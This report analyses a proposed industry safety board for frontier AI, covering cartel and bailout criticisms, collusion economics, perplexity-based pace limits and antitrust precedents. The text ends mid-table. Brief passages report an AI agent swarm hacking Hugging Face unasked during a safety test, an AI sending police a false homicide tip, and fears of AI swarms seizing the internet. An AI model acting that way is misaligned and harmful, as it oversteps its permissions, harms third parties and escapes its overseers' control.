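# Would a safety board run by three AI companies entrench them and lead to a government bailout?

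## What are the three companies planning, and what do critics fear?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to set up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) to write safety standards for the most capable AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini through its laboratory Google DeepMind. All three are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable models, and they compete hard with one another. SAFA would be a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or pays for to set and enforce rules for its members.

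The plan became public in September 2026, in the same weeks that several heads of AI companies called for slower development. Some critics responded that a safety board run by the market leaders would work as a cartel. A separate worry is that the US government will rescue the largest AI companies if the market falls. Combined, these concerns form the argument that the board would shield three companies from competitors, the companies would become too important for the government to let fail, and taxpayers would bear the losses when the companies run out of money.

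### The design of the board

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026 he proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI in place of a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese market-news item. The body would test the most powerful systems before their public release. Hassabis wrote that funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

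Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms and is funded largely by them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and must approve most of its rules, and firms that trade securities for the public generally have to join. The board as now planned would have no public supervisor, and nobody has reported a legal duty to join it. The lack of a supervisor supports the critics, because no official could stop the founders from writing rules that suit them. But if joining is voluntary, a company that disliked the rules could stay out, which weakens the critics' case unless customers, insurers or government buyers come to insist on the rules.

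OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. Most of the detail comes from a single story nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which rests on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and from outlets that relayed it. The fullest relay is by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. It gives the board four tasks:

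- supporting tests by outside parties before a company deploys a model;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turning the voluntary safety promises that each company has already made into concrete practice;
- accrediting independent auditors.

The working group had not settled whether the board should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up and wanted to supplement its tests. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that no one has said what the board could do to a company that broke its rules. Without penalties, the board would depend on the companies' goodwill, whether it acted as a safety regulator or as a cartel.

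The first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They could come under the standards later if their models passed a capability threshold set by the board. Membership rules were still undecided in September. The burden would therefore fall mainly on the founders at first, which doesn't fit well with the claim that the board would simply shut out rivals. But 李 reports that some people in the industry feared the board would become a new barrier to entry, and that competitors, especially open-weight developers, would have trouble taking part in writing the standards. A company exempt at first might later have to meet a threshold set by its competitors.

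The choice of leaders also affects the board's independence. The three companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Other names under discussion for the leading posts included Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano's case shows how few people in this field have the expertise but no tie to a company that the board would judge. The working group had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

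The three companies hoped to launch the board by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by 5 December 2026. No news outlet seems to have reported a launch, and the name SAFA does not seem to have appeared in the news after September. The work may have continued quietly or stalled.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded a similar body, the Frontier Model Forum, which also works on safety and industry standards. The new board would differ mainly by taking a direct part in testing and evaluation. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution, and that this does not necessarily solve the problem.

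### How the government dropped out

In July, a public body seemed more likely than a private one. The Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet the safety of AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Three days after that story, policy researchers wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that industry and the administration could soon agree on a FINRA-style body.

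The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled. Stan attributes this to too little support inside the administration. 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Both accounts may be right. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree among themselves before the government went any further.

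The companies sought federal oversight before turning to self-regulation, which weakens some critics' claim that they chose self-regulation to keep the government out. They may still want rules that suit them, since a company that hopes to shape its regulator would also start by asking for one.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed that the three companies were already discussing such a body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the subject public. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the rate at which it improves its models. One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for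 sharing AI models, during a safety test, although nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

The essay proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this on its own.
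2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Pacing here means taking long enough to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that it is. It does not mean halting training.

The second step includes both common safety standards and a limit on speed, which the public argument often treats as one. The board is responsible for the standards. A limit on speed would be a pace agreement, in which developers settle among themselves how fast to build or release stronger models, and none of the board's reported tasks involves that. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and AI companies have since sought an exemption from antitrust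 law. How well the cartel charge fits depends heavily on whether the board keeps to testing and audits or its founders start using it to agree on speed.

The government resumed a limited role on 29 September, when six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting with President Trump. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says the six signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day, which is apparently the same document. Its four points concern internal controls and independent audits, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough power to keep them from hacking into other systems. An independent committee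 of each company's board is to review the reports on those controls.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, judged the framework a positive step in many ways but one that left questions open.

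The Joint Commitment matters to the argument about cartels in two ways. It includes more companies than the board does, since Meta and Nvidia signed it even though their chief executives had opposed the earlier regulator. It also gives self-regulation the president's approval without giving any public body a say in how the companies carry it out. The administration still makes some demands. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, and the White House responded that companies must report security incidents and repair the harm. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, quote the White House's statement that this process "is not optional".

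Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared in November and turned from agreement among companies to legislation. Under its five principles, developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators into their offices. A speed limit would keep recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and the last principle concerns the pace of the whole field. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI now also supports pacing and has proposed limits on capability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers this change alongside Amodei's plan. A statute would meet part of the objection to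 the board, because elected legislators would write the rules instead of member companies. But it would also bind companies that had never agreed to it, which raises a different suspicion, that the leading companies are shaping the law.

### The case for acting together

The companies argue that competition gives each developer a reason to hurry, even if all would rather go slower, because one that spends extra months on testing may lose customers and researchers to one that does not. Amodei calls this a race to the bottom. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can finally learn something useful in that time by studying today's models. If developers coordinate, they can do that work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

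The other argument for the board is that nobody else is acting. According to Duball, Congress is at an impasse and the president opposes federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI. A company that wants common rules in the next year or so therefore has few options besides working with its competitors.

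The second point seems hard to dispute. The first is too strong if it means that no company can slow down alone. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI, which he runs, would slow down. Anthropic brought in embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone, and Amodei says the company has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. A more careful claim is that one company can slow down somewhat but cannot make the others follow, and that it gives up more the longer it delays.

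The critics' objection concerns the commercial advantage that Amodei mentions. From a smaller company's point of view, an arrangement that lets the leaders slow down without losing their lead makes it harder to catch up with them.

### Who objects, and to what

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the most direct accusation. In a 13 September blog post quoted by The Straits Times, Gomez said the dominant American laboratories were forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with the three companies, so Gomez has something to gain from the accusation, but a badly designed board could also hurt a company like Cohere. The post came out two days before OpenAI confirmed the joint work, so Gomez was not judging the design that later emerged.

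Members of the Trump administration have made a similar complaint. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration used that term for the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Both remarks are about what the companies want from the state, a law and an antitrust exemption, and not about the board's testing or audit rules.

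Other critics think the companies would be too easy on themselves. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

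These objections partly conflict. Gomez fears the board would be strong enough to keep other companies out, while Karpf and Steele fear that self-regulation would be too weak to restrain the leading ones. A board with no power over the companies that founded it would have trouble disciplining anyone else, but it could still do harm by giving Congress a reason not to act.

### The argument in four claims

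The full argument, from safety board to bailout, needs four claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. **The board would restrain competition.** In its strongest form this means that the board would be a cartel, an agreement among competitors to limit price, output or innovation. A pace agreement comes close to that definition on its face. A shared format for incident reports does not.
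2. **The board would entrench the three companies.** Entrenchment is a lasting rise in the leading firms' protection from competitors, beyond what better products earn them. One route to it is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they should restrain.
3. **The government would rescue the companies in a downturn.** A bailout is public support that spares a failing firm's owners or creditors losses they would otherwise bear. Shareholders may lose everything in a bailout if the state pays the lenders. An ordinary government contract at a market price is not a bailout, however welcome the money.
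4. **The board would make that rescue likelier.** This is a comparison. Someone who shows that Washington would save OpenAI has not yet shown that the board has anything to do with it.

Some of these claims can be true without the others. If the three companies agreed to slow down, they could restrain competition for a while but let a fourth company catch up, which would leave nobody entrenched. The government could also rescue an AI company for national security reasons even if the board never existed.

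The four claims also seem to come from different people. Gomez and Sacks discuss competition and capture. The talk of a bailout grew out of a separate dispute over how the companies pay for their computing, but Sacks said in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Steele comes closest to connecting the two subjects, using past financial crises to judge self-regulation in AI, but draws a conclusion about public oversight. No one appears to have made all four claims together, and the claim linking the board to a bailout has the least published argument behind it.

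## Could the three companies gain from slowing down together?

A pace agreement would work as a cartel only if slowing down was profitable for the three companies and each could trust the others to keep to the agreement. Economists have studied both conditions for decades, mostly in price agreements. Their results suggest that a joint slowdown could save OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a lot of money. But it would probably not last unless they could check on one another and no outsider was close enough to overtake them.

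### What a race costs the racers

Suppose three equal companies compete for a market worth $90 billion, and each company's share of the market equals its share of their total research spending. Economists call this a contest, and the figures here are only illustrative. If each company maximizes its own profit, each spends $20 billion, the point at which another dollar of research brings in one more dollar of sales. Each then gets a third of the market, or $30 billion in sales, and keeps $10 billion as profit.

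If all three companies halve their research spending to $10 billion each, their shares stay the same, because shares depend only on how much a company spends relative to the others. Each still earns $30 billion but keeps $20 billion instead of $10 billion, because the spending it cut had only offset its rivals' spending.

In the same example, each company has a reason to cheat. If two companies keep spending $10 billion each, the third does best by spending about $22 billion. It then wins 53 percent of the market and keeps about $25 billion, while the other two keep about $11 billion each.

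The example leaves out the customers, who get better models from some of that research. Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, writes in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026) that competitors cannot be trusted to choose the amount of innovation that is best for society, because they would choose the amount that maximizes their profit, which would almost certainly be much less.

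Racing may also make companies careless, which is the best economic argument for a slowdown. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams of differing skill try to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down but lowers the chance that its AI causes a disaster if it wins. Each team therefore has a reason to skimp on safety, and the danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much they dislike another team winning. An agreement to slow down could, in this model, leave everyone better off, including people who never buy the product.

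The companies could therefore make the same agreement for profit or for safety, so its existence alone doesn't show their motive. Its terms might, because a company that wanted time for safety work would spend some of the savings on that work and let the slowdown end once the work had succeeded.

### When an agreement holds

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive the standard condition for a cartel that nobody can enforce in court. Take *n* equal companies that sell the same product at the same cost. By keeping the price high they share a joint profit of π in each period. The discount factor δ is the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period, so a patient company has a δ close to 1. A company that keeps to the agreement earns

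π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ)).

A company that cheats charges slightly less than the others and takes the whole of π for one period. The others then punish it by selling at cost forever, so it earns nothing more. Keeping to the agreement pays if π / (n(1 − δ)) is at least π, which means

δ ≥ (n − 1)/n.

The threshold for δ is 0.50 for two companies, 0.67 for three and 0.83 for six. Collusion is harder in a larger group because each member has a smaller share to protect and more to take from the others. Unequal shares also make it harder, since the smallest member has the most to gain from cheating. A company with a fifth of the joint profit needs a δ of at least 0.8.

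These thresholds are easier to meet than they look. Three companies can collude at any interest rate below 50 percent per period, and six at any rate below 20 percent. If the others need a year to notice and punish a cheat, a period is a year, and ordinary interest rates are well below both limits. Collusion becomes hard to sustain mainly when the companies doubt that the arrangement will last. At 10 percent interest, three companies could still collude if the chance of the arrangement ending for some outside reason were as high as about 27 percent a year, but six could do so only if it were no more than about 8 percent.

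A race over capability differs from this model in some ways that make a joint slowdown easier to sustain and others that make it harder. A company that cuts its price gains for one period before the others match it, whereas a developer that secretly trains a stronger AI model keeps that model. If the developer then uses it to speed up its research, its lead could grow even while the others punish it by racing again, so the threat of punishment would deter very little. Ivaldi and colleagues also list innovation among the factors that make collusion harder.

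On the other hand, a developer that cheats doesn't win every customer immediately. In the contest above, cheating raises a company's profit from $20 billion to $25 billion for one period, whereas in the price model it would triple the profit. If the others respond by returning to the full race, a δ of about 0.34 is enough for all three to keep to the agreement. Companies that fear a disaster have a further reason to comply, since it would hurt them too. So the figure of 0.67 may be too high or too low for AI, depending mostly on whether having a lead makes it easier to extend it.

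### How long real cartels last

Many cartels last for years. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed a wide range of studies of price-fixing and market-sharing cartels and found an average life of about five years. Many collapsed within a year, others lasted between five and ten years, and some lasted decades. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990, and found that they lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. The 120 Brazilian cartels in *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* averaged four years, and about a fifth lasted less than three months. Most of these figures come from cartels that prosecutors caught, so they may not be typical of cartels that stayed hidden or fell apart before anyone noticed.

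Cheating may not be the main reason cartels fail, though theorists have worried about it most. In the nineteen industry case studies that Levenstein and Suslow compared in 2006, cheating ended fewer than one in ten cartel episodes. The entry of new competitors ended just over a third, and disputes over how to share the gains ended about a quarter. In broader surveys the figure for cheating is higher, from 24 to 59 percent, but it also includes disagreement among members.

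The vitamin B6 cartel shows how quickly outsiders can undo an agreement. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the cartel's members gave up the following year. Chinese AI developers might need longer to have a similar effect, because AI models differ from one developer to another, while vitamin B6 is the same whoever makes it. But a slowdown, unlike a price agreement, would require members to neglect profitable innovations, and Levenstein and Suslow cite an argument that outsiders enter cartelized industries partly because of such neglect.

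In the 2010 study, companies close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding, but changes in market interest rates had no apparent effect on otherwise stable cartels. Cartels were less likely to break up if they compensated members whose sales fell short of their allotted share, and more likely to break up if they retaliated against members that cheated. Many successful cartels invested in monitoring, for example by sending their sales figures to a trade association or an independent auditor.

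### Could the companies check on one another?

Members of a cartel can compare sales figures, but AI developers train their models in secret, so an agreement on pace needs a number that each company can report and the others can verify. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as such a number, proposing that developers use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

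Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. If the model gives the *N* words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Pachocki's measure applies to a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large amount of text. Under the proposal, developers would commit to not going below shared limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

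Each developer could make that commitment on its own, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reads the proposal. To an economist the difference from an agreement is small. Ivaldi and colleagues use "tacit collusion" for companies that reach a cartel's result without necessarily communicating at all, and public limits with published scores would make that easier. (Whether the law sees a difference is a separate matter.)

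Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores and admitted that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Shared measurements help companies that have agreed to slow down, but if the limits never come, they could make the race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take less care when they know more about one another's capabilities and their own.

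Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They wrote that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal therefore lacks the monitoring and penalties that, in theory, hold a cartel together.

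Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but listed three drawbacks of loss as a limit:

- **It misses half of the training.** After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 yet scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
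- **It is easy to game.** A developer could change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable, and this would cost almost nothing.
- **It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks that this stage carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to words that do occur. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the company's training code and data. Even then, it might not always be clear what counts as cheating. Mowshowitz points out in Don't Worry About the Vase's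 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that even honest scores are hard to compare, because companies use different data and split text into different units. Larsen and colleagues consider this problem easier to solve, since a third party could test every company on one shared dataset.

Their other objection is more relevant to whether an agreement could last. A cap on perplexity doesn't stop researchers from discovering better training methods, so unused discoveries would accumulate. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes a similar concern to Anthropic. A company that broke the agreement after a year could apply all the stored discoveries at once and might return almost to where it would have been without the cap. The reward for cheating would grow the longer everyone complied, whereas in the price model it stays the same. Larsen and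 colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as a first step, preferably together with limits on the discoveries.

Much of the progress would also continue under a cap. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts we can assume the same of the leading companies' models, but if it holds for them, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

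Companies that distrust one another therefore could not reliably police a pace agreement using perplexity alone. It would work much better with outside auditors who can inspect training runs. Accrediting auditors is one of the board's planned tasks, so even a board set up only for safety could make a pace agreement easier to enforce.

### The rivals who would not wait

At least four large American companies outside the founding three train their own models: Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and Amazon has one in Anthropic, so each would lose something by overtaking the company it invested in. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release strong open-weight models, and smaller companies such as Cohere compete for business customers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes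 that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge. This competition gives the American companies a motive to restrain outsiders, but it also makes slowing down riskier if the outsiders don't slow down too.

Estimates of the outsiders' lag are rough and quickly outdated. Epoch AI, a research institute that compares models, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. By Ivanov's figures, the frontier has gained 16.6 points a year on Epoch's combined index of capability, while the best open-weight models have gained 13.3 since developers began releasing models that reason step by step. On those trends, the open-weight developers were slowly falling further behind.

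A slowdown could reverse that. The table shows how much of an assumed six-month lead over the best outsider the three companies would keep after the waits of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's November plan, if the outsider keeps up its pace. In the first case a wait stops all progress, and in the second work continues at half speed with the help of older models.

| Length and effect of each wait | Lead after one wait | After two | After three |
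|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days, no progress | 4 months | 2 months | none |
| 90 days, no progress | 3 months | none | 3 months behind |
| 60 days, half speed | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 90 days, half speed | 4.5 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

The half-speed rows are closer to Amodei's plan, which would let research continue and would not by itself keep finished models from customers. The table may also overstate the loss, because outsiders learn from the leaders' models and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. A lasting cap would have an effect similar to that of repeated waits. If it halved the leaders' rate of progress while open-weight developers kept gaining 13.3 points a year, a six-month lead would disappear in about 20 months.

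Whether the three companies make more money by slowing down together depends on how many outsiders keep racing. If the earlier contest also includes a fourth company, as strong as the others, each company keeps $5.6 billion when all four race. If the three halve their research and the outsider refuses to slow down, responding in its own interest, each of the three keeps $7.5 billion, but its market share drops from 25 to 18 percent while the outsider's rises to 47 percent. With two such outsiders, slowing down reduces what each of the three keeps from $3.6 billion to $3.4 billion and cuts its market share from 20 to 12 percent.

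A single short wait would therefore probably do the three companies little harm, and they might even profit from it, as long as they are well ahead and the outsiders are weaker. Repeated waits or a lasting cap would hurt them once the lost time approached the length of their lead, or once two or more outsiders could match them. Beyond that point, they would need the outsiders to slow down too, through a wider agreement or rules that bind everyone. Companies that wanted only profit would seek such rules, but so would companies that wanted only safety, because a slowdown doesn't protect anyone if it lets a less careful developer take the lead.

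## Would antitrust law allow the agreement?

US antitrust law would probably allow the three companies to write safety standards together, but not to agree on how fast they may improve their models. The first section of the main statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", which can include limits on innovation as well as on prices. A company that breaks it risks a criminal fine of up to $100 million, and customers who sue and win collect three times their losses.

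### Two ways of judging an agreement

Courts treat some agreements among competitors, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal (*per se*), so the plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefit, as Lawfare explains in an article on cooperation between AI laboratories. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies may answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

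The benefit must be to competition, which is a serious problem for a pace agreement. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition itself is dangerous. The AI companies' case for slowing down together is very similar, so they could lose in court even if they are right about the danger.

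Herbert Hovenkamp makes much the same distinction in The Monopoly Problem. He thinks courts are unlikely to accept a "naked" agreement to restrain innovation, one that serves no legitimate joint project, although a sufficiently powerful threat might change their position. A properly designed standard-setting organisation has much better prospects. About 600 private ones operate in the United States, and the Supreme Court first approved standard-setting by competitors in 1925, in a case about maple flooring. The Court became very suspicious of private safety standards in the 1960s, but judges now apply the rule of reason unless the standard is a cover for a cartel.

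To win against a standards body, a plaintiff must show that the body has market power and that its standard actually limits competition on price or quality. Hovenkamp notes that a body covering a whole industry usually has market power. A board that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control might well have it too, so the outcome of a lawsuit would probably depend on how the board behaved.

### When carmakers agreed not to innovate

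The closest American precedent for a pace agreement is the Justice Department's January 1969 lawsuit against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back devices that reduce air pollution from cars. The companies shared their patents and described the work as a joint effort to solve a public problem. According to the complaint, they had agreed that none would install a device before the others. In 1964 they allegedly tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 model year. After the state approved devices from outside suppliers, the carmakers found that they could install controls on 1966 models.

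The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting guilt, under a consent decree, which a court approves and can enforce. It barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license their patents on such devices free of charge. No court ruled on the facts, so the case shows what the Justice Department was willing to challenge but does not bind later judges.

The European Commission went further in 2021, when it found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded from 2009 to 2014 over AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. The companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car could drive between refills. In doing so, they assured one another that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total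 and spared Daimler, which had revealed the cartel. It had never before punished a cartel that concerned only technical development. But it did not object to some of the companies' other technical cooperation, such as a common design for the AdBlue filler neck.

The AI companies can point out that, unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, they would be holding back a product that might endanger it. That large difference might help them in Europe, where the law exempts some restrictive agreements that bring consumers enough benefit. It would help less in the United States because of the engineers' case.

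### When a safety standard ends up in court

The board's reported work on testing, incident reports and auditors looks more like the conduct in the cases about standards. In *Eliason*, a maker of commercial refrigerators sued the National Sanitation Foundation for refusing to approve its design. A federal appeals court sided with the foundation in 1980. The foundation's standards gave manufacturers reasonable and objective requirements before they sold anything, and states could use them in writing their own rules. The court held that a challenger must show either that the standards body discriminated in favour of the challenger's competitors or that its conduct as a whole was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable. A developer whose model failed a fair safety test would therefore have a weak case.

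*Allied Tube*, a 1988 Supreme Court case, shows how competitors can abuse a procedure that looks fair. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit spent more than $100,000 to have 230 people join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube, the largest steel producer involved, argued that it had only tried to influence legislation, which antitrust law permits. The Court disagreed, partly because the people voting had economic reasons to restrain competition and no public official had chosen them.

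In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held a standards body, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, liable for a scheme it had neither approved nor gained from. Hydrolevel had developed a new device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer sat on one of the society's committees and helped draft a question to it about such devices. The committee's chairman, who had also helped with the question, wrote a reply implying that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and the manufacturer's salespeople showed the reply to customers. An AI board that let its founders' employees judge a competitor's model would risk the same liability.

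Standards threaten competition more when companies refuse to deal with anyone who lacks approval. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a heater company alleged that gas utilities would not supply gas for its burners because they lacked a trade association's seal. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed without requiring proof of harm to the wider market. The equivalent in AI would be an agreement among cloud providers to run only models the board had approved.

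### Why FINRA's protection would not carry over

Hassabis took FINRA as a model for the board, but FINRA's legal position depends on oversight by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused investment banks of conspiring to inflate the price of newly issued technology shares. The Supreme Court dismissed the antitrust claims because they were clearly incompatible with securities law. The SEC had the authority to regulate this conduct and was using it, and antitrust courts might have punished conduct that the SEC would permit. The defendants were banks, but similar reasoning gives FINRA some immunity for activities that the SEC supervises.

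The immunity doesn't extend much beyond what an agency supervises. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas securities dealers, without giving the dealers a hearing or an explanation. The Securities and Exchange Commission had no power to review that decision, so the Supreme Court let the dealers sue under antitrust law. No agency would supervise the planned AI board.

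In *North Carolina Dental* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by active competitors has no antitrust immunity unless the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions and have the power to veto or change them. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but practising dentists held six of its eight seats, and it had sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. This immunity covers only conduct under state authority, so a private AI board would have no claim to it.

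The White House told the companies to agree among themselves, but that doesn't help their legal case much either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies defended a scheme to raise petrol prices on the grounds that federal officials had known about it and approved it. The Supreme Court answered that only Congress could grant immunity from antitrust law.

### What the companies could and could not do

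The table applies these cases to a board without public oversight. The assessments are rough because no court has decided a case about cooperation on AI safety.

| Joint action | Closest precedent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A common format for incident reports | *Eliason* | Lawful |
| Accrediting auditors by open, objective criteria | *Eliason* | Lawful |
| Setting the threshold at which outsiders come under the rules | *Allied Tube* | Depends on who votes and on what evidence |
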